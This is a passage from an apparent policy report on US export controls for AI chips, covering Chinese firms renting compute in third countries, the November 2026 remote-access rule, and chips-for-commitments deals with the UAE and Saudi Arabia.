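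Global Times cites a CNBC report forecasting that tighter access to Nvidia's chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. Xiang, an analyst quoted in the article, agreed that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. His agreement is notable because it appeared in a Chinese state newspaper. He expects China to do better at making cheap, practical AI for many users.

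The evidence from 2026 gives Amodei's side the stronger case about the near term. Chinese companies still want American chips for training and pay heavily to get them. The plan to slow China's chip industry by selling H200s to China has worked poorly, because Beijing saw the risk of dependence and limited imports. Huang could reply that the sales came too late. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, says the 2022 controls may have surprised Beijing, and that China has since made real progress in building its own supply chain. An open market might have kept Chinese companies buying from Nvidia for longer. But Beijing had already called for more domestic chips in its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, so it would probably have supported Huawei and SMIC anyway.

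The dispute over selling finished chips also leaves out the machines that make them. Banning chip sales increases demand for Huawei's chips, but SMIC can produce fewer of those if machine sales are banned too. A government could therefore allow H200 sales and still withhold the machines, or withhold both. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April, would further restrict sales of this equipment.

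China has more power to retaliate against such measures than most targets of export controls do. When the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, which many industries need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended their measures under a trade truce. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that new equipment restrictions would probably be "a pretty big red line" for China. The controls that would most hold back Huawei are therefore also among the most likely to provoke retaliation.

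## Chinese firms renting US chips in third countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. It sent its data and programs there over the internet, trained or ran its model on the chips, and received the results the same way. No chip entered China, and the US export rules dealt mainly with where chips went.

Renting restored some of what Chinese developers lost under the export controls (s in the inequality (1 − s)L > c). The data-centre operators rented out the chips to make money, so the developers did not need a patron. In November 2026 the United States tried to close this gap with a rule that covers data centres worldwide, including those that foreign companies own outside the United States.

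### How renting escaped the export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, used to treat renting out computers as a service rather than an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

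The opinion became important for AI once Chinese firms could no longer buy the best chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand then fell in China and rose in its neighbours, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. Those rankings are a poor measure of how much Chinese firms rented, since the data centres may have had other customers and some of the chips were probably smuggled to China.

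In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict chip exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. This stopped a Chinese company from freely buying chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. BIS did not specify in the rule whether a chip that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one was also "for" the Chinese company. In guidance from the end of May 2026, BIS (2026) repeated that exporters needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere. It also said that "bona fide operators" of data centres need not stop using or servicing their chips, but did not define the term, as Holland & Knight (2026) noted.

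In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of giving the US such broad power over a cross-border service. The bill had still not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

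### Megaspeed and the difference between renting and diversion

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has been accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which is more serious than renting them out. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says the US government had reportedly wanted to put the company on a special entity list, which would restrict what exporters could send it.

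None of this proves that Megaspeed's chips reached China, or gives a reliable number of chips. A listing would not prove it either, because it would be an official's judgement about risk, not a court's finding of guilt. The evidence that somebody is diverting chips is stronger than the evidence against Megaspeed. It includes the Financial Times estimate of smuggling in 2025 and a report in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that Nvidia's B300 chips, from the banned Blackwell generation, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

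Diversion and renting call for different checks. An inspector who suspects diversion can count the chips in the building. A count won't detect renting by a Chinese company, because the chips are all where they should be and only the operator's customer records show who is using them.

Nvidia itself tried to limit this renting. Earlier in November, it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The figure probably reflects an older export rule. BIS interprets that rule as covering chips for a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is a Chinese company, meaning one that uses more than half of the total computing power. A percentage limit still lets a large operator rent many chips to Chinese customers, such as 4,900 in a data centre with 10,000.

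### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day of the Trump–Xi meeting. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It refers to "SI" (super intelligence) chips because an executive order has replaced the term "AI" in US government documents.

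The main provision is an end-use control, which requires a licence because of what an item will be used for or who will use it. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), summed over all the chips concerned. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The data centre can be anywhere. BIS will decide on applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals outright.

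The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The rule also covers access through an intermediary. If a Thai data centre rents chips to a Singaporean software firm that uses them to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the rule counts this as access for the Shenzhen company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the rule covers training or supplying models for restricted firms as well as renting them the hardware.

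The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese firm, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, although the chips have not moved. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers have to warn their customers about this requirement. According to WilmerHale, the rule also covers data centres that American companies run abroad.

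#### Customer checks

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which includes being aware that such use is highly likely. On its own, this standard would reward suppliers for not asking questions, so BIS expects them to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships. Otherwise, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the restricted use.

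This gives data centres a strong reason to answer, but they may not know enough to do so. An operator normally knows who pays the bill, and perhaps who owns that company, but may have no right to ask what the customer's own customers are doing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they now need. An American supplier also cannot easily check an answer from a data centre in Jakarta. The system should work reasonably well for large, well-known Chinese companies and less well for new firms whose owners are hard to identify.

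#### Existing customers and recommendation systems

Data centres that already supplied restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot close a data centre in Malaysia or remove its chips, but it can refuse to allow further chip exports to the operator. This threat is serious for a company that plans to expand or will need the next generation of chips, but weak for one that has all the chips it wants and can earn enough from Chinese customers before those chips become outdated.

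The operator also has to guess whether the policy will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. An operator that expects US policy to change again has a reason to keep its Chinese customers and wait.

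Recommendation systems are exempt. A Chinese online shop or social network can rent any number of chips to choose which products or posts to show people, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and it must not generate new content. That condition will be hard to check from outside, since chips used to rank videos can later be used to train a chatbot.

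#### The five added countries

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. BIS can add other countries. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

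A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for a server that an American competitor in the same country can import without one. The exemption makes sense for enforcement, because BIS can investigate and penalise an American parent company at home. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five countries that want their own data-centre industries. That advantage may not last, as President Trump has recently spoken of restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

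### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100, the Nvidia chip that many data centres use for AI, is as fast as the H200 and has the same TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

TechCrunch's figure, which The Vanguard USA repeats, is about 750.

Chips that are training a model spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of their maximum speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. Over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, 760 chips would perform

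760 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company that stayed just within the American threshold would reach about a quarter of that in 90 days and all of it in a little over a year.

The estimate depends on the numerical precision the company uses in training. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both because TPP counts each 8-bit operation half as much. A developer that could do most of its training in 8-bit arithmetic might therefore get close to half of the EU figure in the same 90 days.

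The threshold limits how many chips a company can use at once, but not how long it can use them. It would seriously delay a developer trying to train a model as large as the leading American ones, which take far more than 10²⁵ operations to train. It would do much less to stop a developer from training smaller models, adapting an existing one or running a finished one for customers.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and its description suggests that BIS counts the combined access of all restricted companies at a data centre. In that case, four unrelated Chinese firms with 200 H100s each would put the operator over the limit, although none could train a very large model. But the rule does not appear to combine what one Chinese company rents from separate, unconnected operators. Such scattered capacity is of limited use for training one big model, because the chips have to exchange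 data constantly and connecting the sites could make them "linked". It is more useful for running models.

The examples below show how the rule applies to H100s. "Chinese" means that the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

| Situation | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A German operator with 2,000 chips rents 500 to a Chinese developer | No |
| The same operator increases this to 1,000 | Yes, although the chips stay where they are |
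| A German operator rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese shop only for product recommendations | No, if the exporter reports it |
| A Malaysian operator imports 100 chips for Malaysian customers | Yes |
| An American operator imports 100 chips into Malaysia for the same customers | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| An American operator in Malaysia rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer | Yes |

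### Objections to the rule's legal basis

BIS may not have the power to impose all of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau regulate exports, and for years the bureau said that renting out computing capacity was not an export. It also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The policy institute IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* likewise argues that existing controls do not clearly reach rented computing power and that the bill would resolve the ambiguity. An operator challenging the rule could cite the bureau's past statements as evidence that it lacks the authority.

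BIS's best defence is that the rule formally regulates the hardware, not the rental. This defence is good for new shipments, because the chips are physically exported and only the kind of use that requires a licence is new. It is weaker when an operator already has the chips and takes on a Chinese customer, because BIS then has to describe a new rental contract as a "transfer" of equipment that has not moved. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline, where even the customer may be the same. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for these data centres.

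A second dispute is over whether past rentals broke an older rule. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the bureau also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because the chips were already "for an entity" in China. WilmerHale describes a narrower claim by the bureau, that the older rule covers cases such as a Chinese company buying the chips or using more than half of a data centre's capacity. BIS tells companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

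The narrower claim is plausible, since a company that rents most of a data centre's capacity is hard to distinguish from the company the chips were bought for. The broader claim is difficult to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and with the rule itself, which calls its limits on data centres "new restrictions" and gives existing data centres time to apply for a licence.

Foreign operators may be reluctant to test these arguments in court. A company that won the right to keep renting out its current chips would still need BIS's permission for many future purchases, and it could expect BIS to scrutinize its next application.

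### China's promised countermeasures

China objected within a day or so of the rule's release. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promised unspecified countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The warning came days before the summit, so it may have been partly a bargaining position (Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026)).

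The complaint about jurisdiction has some force, because the rule can govern a contract between a Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer. But the United States enforces the rule by threatening to withhold future chip supplies, as it did with TSMC, rather than by sending officials into Malaysia. Malaysia can still allow the rental under its own law, and the operator then has to decide whether the Chinese customer is worth more than its future supply of chips.

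China has similar power over other materials, as it showed with its rare-earth controls in October 2025. Restricting those exports would hurt American industry but would not restore Chinese developers' access to the chips.

### The country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier attempt to manage the same problem. The Biden administration had published it in January 2025, a few days before leaving office. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers that determined which restrictions and exceptions applied, and it let approved data-centre operators obtain chips on easier terms if they met security and reporting conditions. Close allies faced the fewest restrictions and countries under arms embargoes the most, with most of the world in between. The Bureau of Industry and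 Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

After protests from industry and American partners and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration left the gap open for another eighteen months.

The Diffusion Rule's tiers depended mainly on the country receiving the chips, while the November rule depends mainly on who will use them, apart from the provision for the five added countries. Limits by country are easier to enforce because a customs officer can see where a shipment is going, but they also restrict people who have done nothing wrong, such as a hospital in a middle-tier country that wants to run a medical model. A rule based on users does not restrict the hospital unless its country is on the list, but enforcing it requires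 finding out who the users are.

The Trump administration's new rule may be stricter than Biden's Diffusion Rule in one respect. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export low-volume orders without a licence, up to a limit more than twice the new threshold. The comparison is inexact because that limit applied to chip orders, while the new threshold applies to access by restricted companies. Still, a small data centre with mainly Chinese customers might have been able to buy its chips without a licence under the Diffusion Rule but would need one under the new rule.

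### What Malaysia and Singapore can do as hosts

Countries that host the data centres have powers that BIS lacks. They can enter a building, demand records, fine an operator or cut off its electricity. Singapore can investigate Megaspeed as a company on its territory, whereas the United States has to rely on Megaspeed's suppliers, US intelligence or Singapore's help.

Malaysia has begun to use some of these powers. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The two figures can be checked against each other. An operator that has imported 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 2,000 should be able to explain where the rest are.

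These measures are aimed at missing chips and would not reveal a Chinese company renting chips that are still in Malaysia, because a chip uses the same electricity no matter who is using it. To help enforce the American rule, Malaysia would have to collect information about customers and their owners. It has less reason to do that than to look for smuggled chips, because a smuggler deceives the Malaysian authorities as well as the American ones, while a Chinese developer that rents local servers brings in business and may break no Malaysian law.

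BIS has pressed such governments mainly with threats. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It could also blacklist the companies involved. These threats may persuade a government to investigate smuggling, which it has its own reasons to stop. Persuading it to turn away lawful Chinese customers is harder, especially when its own companies need licences that their American competitors do not. The Gulf states, by contrast, negotiated commitments in return for their chips.

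Malaysia and Singapore can help the United States stop chips from being diverted without accepting that it may decide who rents computers on their territory. They could check that no chips are missing from their data centres and leave customer checks to the suppliers and operators, who would lose access to American chips if they got the checks wrong.

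## Chips in return for commitments in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and plenty of money for data centres, but they need American permission to buy the best AI chips. The Biden administration limited sales to them because it feared China would get the technology. The United States has since used access to the chips to obtain commitments from both countries, which makes the Gulf the main case of engagement through compute leverage.

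The most important buyer in the UAE is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser. In Saudi Arabia it is Humain, which is owned by the Public Investment Fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

### Huawei and the Microsoft agreement

G42 made its first concession before anyone had promised it chips. In late 2023 it said it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its Chinese investments and moving to non-Chinese equipment (Middle East AI News, *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). The White House approved of the investment because it pushed out Huawei (Lim, *The White House explains why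 it liked Microsoft's investment*, 2024).

No inspector has publicly confirmed that all the Huawei equipment is gone. Two years later the State Department still hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may have been the reason for those concerns.

The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, the parties are G42 and Microsoft, which drew it up in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft (2024) calls it binding and says it covers compliance with American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity.

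This kind of assurance agreement is a form of conditional access. G42 gets Microsoft's money and technology as long as it keeps its promises, and a private company does much of the supervising. Microsoft's seat on G42's board lets it see more of the business than an official in Washington could. But Microsoft is a shareholder and a supplier, so it would lose money by exposing a serious breach.

### From the campus to licence-free chips

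On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres. Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, estimated that it could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips (The National (2025)). G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate it. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, with checks on customers' identities.

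The UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It agreed to align its national-security rules more closely with American ones and prevent the diversion of US technology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) presents the agreement as support for an earlier Emirati promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

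American officials disagreed about whether G42 should have chips of its own. In July 2025 the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any for the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Middle East Eye. But in November the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". That would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts in each country, and 100 megawatts is 2% of the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus.

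On 10 July 2026 the department went much further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive an unlimited number of advanced chips there without a licence. Less than a year earlier, the department had not wanted to supply G42.

Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences.

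Deliveries have been much slower than the announcements. Humain received its first Nvidia chips in December 2025. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced his country's first batch on 8 May 2026 (Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026)). Just Security reports that G42 had received only that batch, of unstated size, before the July rule.

By the end of August 2026, Humain was also serving customers with chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). In October it agreed with Nvidia on about 27,000 more Nvidia chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that about 6,000 of these were due to start arriving before the end of the year and the other 21,000 from mid-2027, subject to final agreements.

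### Who checks the promises

The table lists the main promises, who is in a position to check them, and what the promising side could lose.

| Promise | Who can check | What a breach puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| G42 follows the 2024 assurance agreement | Microsoft | The partnership with Microsoft |
| The campus screens its customers | The American operators and both governments | No published penalty |
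| The UAE prevents diversion of chips | BIS and Emirati authorities | The country's favourable export status |
| G42 and Humain meet the November 2025 conditions | BIS | Their licences |
| The UAE matches its data centres with American ones | A joint working group | No published penalty |
| G42 and Core42 become US companies by 6 April 2027 | BIS | Licence-free access |

Only the last promise has both a date and an automatic consequence. Unless BIS decides otherwise, the two companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027, and if they are not American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Emirati officials have said G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal. This would bring G42 within American regulatory reach, although its data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi.

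The security conditions are harder to assess because the Commerce Department did not publish them. People familiar with the November licences would not describe the conditions to Hawkins (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company had already put safeguards in place against diversion and unauthorised remote access (Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*), but outsiders cannot compare these with the unpublished conditions.

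The joint working group also started slowly. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* said the governments would set it up within 30 days to implement and monitor the agreement. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months after Trump's visit.

The working group will find the promise on data centres fairly easy to check, because it can compare their size and power. The $1.4 trillion investment pledge will be harder to check. The July rule values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but the White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. The larger figure presumably includes shares and other financial holdings. If the two governments do not agree on what counts, the UAE could meet its target partly by relabelling money it would have invested anyway.

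### What the promises leave out

Hardly any of this concerns AI safety, meaning the prevention of dangerous model behaviour or misuse. The governments' published commitments cover who gets the chips, who uses them and where the money goes. The exception is the Microsoft agreement, in which both companies commit to "world-leading standards in AI safety and security" (Microsoft and G42's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi’s G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (2024)), though that phrase doesn't set a specific test for models to pass.

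The United States could have asked for more, such as requiring G42 to test whether any large model it trains could help with biological weapons and to report the results. Checking this would have been easier than in China, because American companies were due to operate the campus and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. The UAE probably wouldn't have turned down the chips over such a request. More likely, Washington didn't ask, since the Trump administration saw the agreement mainly as a way to spread American technology and keep it from China.

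### The case for the deals

Supporters argue that if the United States refuses to sell chips to a Gulf state, that state will buy Chinese ones, and the United States will have no say over how those chips are used. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute adds that the security standards in these agreements will encourage other emerging markets to choose American technology (Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*).

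G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is the best evidence for the view that conditions need a continuing relationship. The company gave up working relationships for the prospect of American technology, and it would have lost that incentive if the United States had refused to deal with it. It then built a system for controlling sensitive equipment, which it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. The State Department said the system was operating before the first chips arrived. The department and G42 both had an interest in praising the system, but its existence still supports this view.

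The threat to buy from China is less convincing for the most advanced chips. Huawei cannot meet demand for comparable processors even in China, so it is unlikely to have hundreds of thousands to spare for Abu Dhabi. So in the inequality (1 − s)L > c, s, the share of the loss that another supplier could offset, was probably small for training large models. It may have been larger for running finished models, which Chinese chips handle better than training. Washington could therefore have asked for stricter terms than the argument implies.

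Al Otaiba told an American audience in May 2026, "We are not hedging," but his government has kept some other options. Just Security notes that the Abu Dhabi investor MGX recently put more money into a data centre near Paris whose main tenant is the French developer Mistral.

### Leverage after the chips arrive

The main objection is that a supplier has less to threaten once the buyer has the goods. A simple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a company wants 100,000 chips in four equal shipments and values each at one unit. Suppose too that an installed chip loses a fifth of its value if American firms stop providing parts, repairs and software. What the United States can take away is then

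L = chips still to come + 0.2 × chips installed.

Before the first shipment, L is 100,000. After the third it is 25,000 + 0.2 × 75,000 = 40,000, and after the fourth it is 20,000. If the burden of keeping the promises is 30,000 on the same scale, the company has a reason to keep them until the last shipment arrives and to break them afterwards. These figures are invented, and they leave out the company's wish to buy the next generation of chips, which would raise L again every year or two.

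Small shipments therefore preserve leverage. Most of the chips in Humain's October agreement will not arrive until at least mid-2027, so the United States can still refuse to license them. Under the July rule, it gives up much of this leverage over G42, which can order as many chips as it likes until its approval expires in April 2027 and so has a reason to order heavily before then. Space and electricity will limit how many G42 can use. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the first 200 megawatts of the campus would hold about 70,000.

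Verification may also have weakened. Just Security argues that the July rule removed the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, because BIS had imposed them through licences that G42 no longer needs. It adds that the United States now has less visibility into the data centres and less legal authority over them, which could make it harder to protect the weights of advanced models from theft.

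The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* goes too far in saying that the administration removed all restrictions on chip sales to the Emirati government and G42, because the rule keeps BIS's controls on particular uses and users in force for approved companies. The November 2026 rule on remote access should therefore limit how much computing power G42 can rent to Chinese firms, but it does not restore the reporting conditions attached to the earlier licences.

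Critics also question the motives behind the terms. Just Security reports that, before the November 2025 licences, Sheikh Tahnoon spent half a billion dollars on a share of a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced the decision. The July rule gives other reasons, including Emirati support in the war with Iran and the UAE's importance as a trading partner.

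Commercial aims did affect enforcement more directly. The Commerce Department reportedly authorised the 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. A government that uses chip licences to obtain investment is less able to use them for security, because it will be reluctant to stop shipments to a partner that is investing as promised.

### Dependence on both sides

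After the first shipment of chips, Gulf operators still depend on American companies for replacement parts, software and the next generation of hardware, most of which Nvidia provides. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, November 2026), published after the upheaval at the top of Nvidia, described the company's troubles as a threat to both countries' plans. Humain's AMD systems reduce its dependence on Nvidia, but AMD's chips fall under the same American export controls.

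American firms are coming to rely on the Gulf for money, electricity and sites. G42 is building a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE for OpenAI. Humain plans a facility of more than 500 megawatts with xAI, and Amazon plans to run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. Humain's October agreement with Nvidia covers 84 megawatts of capacity, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer.

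Investment deals can also include commitments about where a company does its computing. Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video-generating models, and Luma agreed to move some of its computing to Saudi Arabia (Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*).

For now, the UAE is the more dependent side. OpenAI or Amazon could build elsewhere, at some cost and delay, whereas G42 has no comparable alternative source of chips. The balance could change if American developers come to run a large share of their services from Abu Dhabi. Washington would then hesitate to cut off a data centre whose operator breaks its commitments, because American companies and their customers would lose the use of it too.

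### Attacks on data centres during the war with Iran

Data centres in the Gulf can also be military targets. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iran struck back at the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Stargate campus in a video. Just Security wrote in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March and that Iranian missiles had just hit its data centres in Bahrain again. These accounts come from analysts, not Amazon, so they are more reliable on where Iran struck than on how much computing power was lost.

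The war has also weakened the economic case for building data centres in the Gulf. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the UAE, against about two years in the United States. A Just Security article assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

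Companies have not abandoned their plans for the region. In October, four days after a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people, Nvidia said its plans there had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), though it has an incentive to say so because it wants to sell chips there.

Some operators are considering several smaller sites instead of one large one, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026). This would make it harder for Iran to destroy a country's computing capacity in one strike, but BIS's officer in the UAE would have more buildings to check for missing chips.

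## Compute and territory compared as leverage

The United States could obtain commitments from the Gulf states because they had nowhere else to buy the best AI chips. In its dispute with DeepSeek, Italy could withhold only access to people and companies in Italy. Many governments, like Italy's, have some territorial leverage but no compute leverage.

### Why governments can control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, because a government can keep a physical object from someone, while anyone can copy an algorithm. Chips are also quantifiable, because officials can count them and calculate their performance. And very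 few companies make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as manufacturers of the most advanced processors as of 2023. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines for making such chips.

These advantages apply to large-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little computing power. They still recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, so their approach needs other rules alongside it.

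### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate developers partly through these companies, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, check customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who break the rules.

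Providers already have much of the information they would need, because they bill customers by the type of chip and the hours used. They can probably tell from technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. They cannot check what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data.

The United States began to build such a system with an executive order in October 2023, which told American providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

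The proposal has two weaknesses. Developers can move to a country where providers check their customers less, so Heim and colleagues say the proposal depends on adoption by many governments. Some leading developers also own their data centres or have close ties to a provider, as OpenAI has with Microsoft. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's internal computing too, but a company's reports on itself are less reliable than its reports on a customer.

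### Who has a claim over a data centre

Leverage from compute belongs to the few countries with chip designers, chip factories and toolmakers, above all the United States. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari cites research that contrasts a "Compute North", which can govern how developers train models, with a "Compute South", which is mostly limited to governing how companies offer finished models.

Several governments may have a claim over the same data centre through its location, operator or chips. Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States gives a rough idea of how these claims are distributed.

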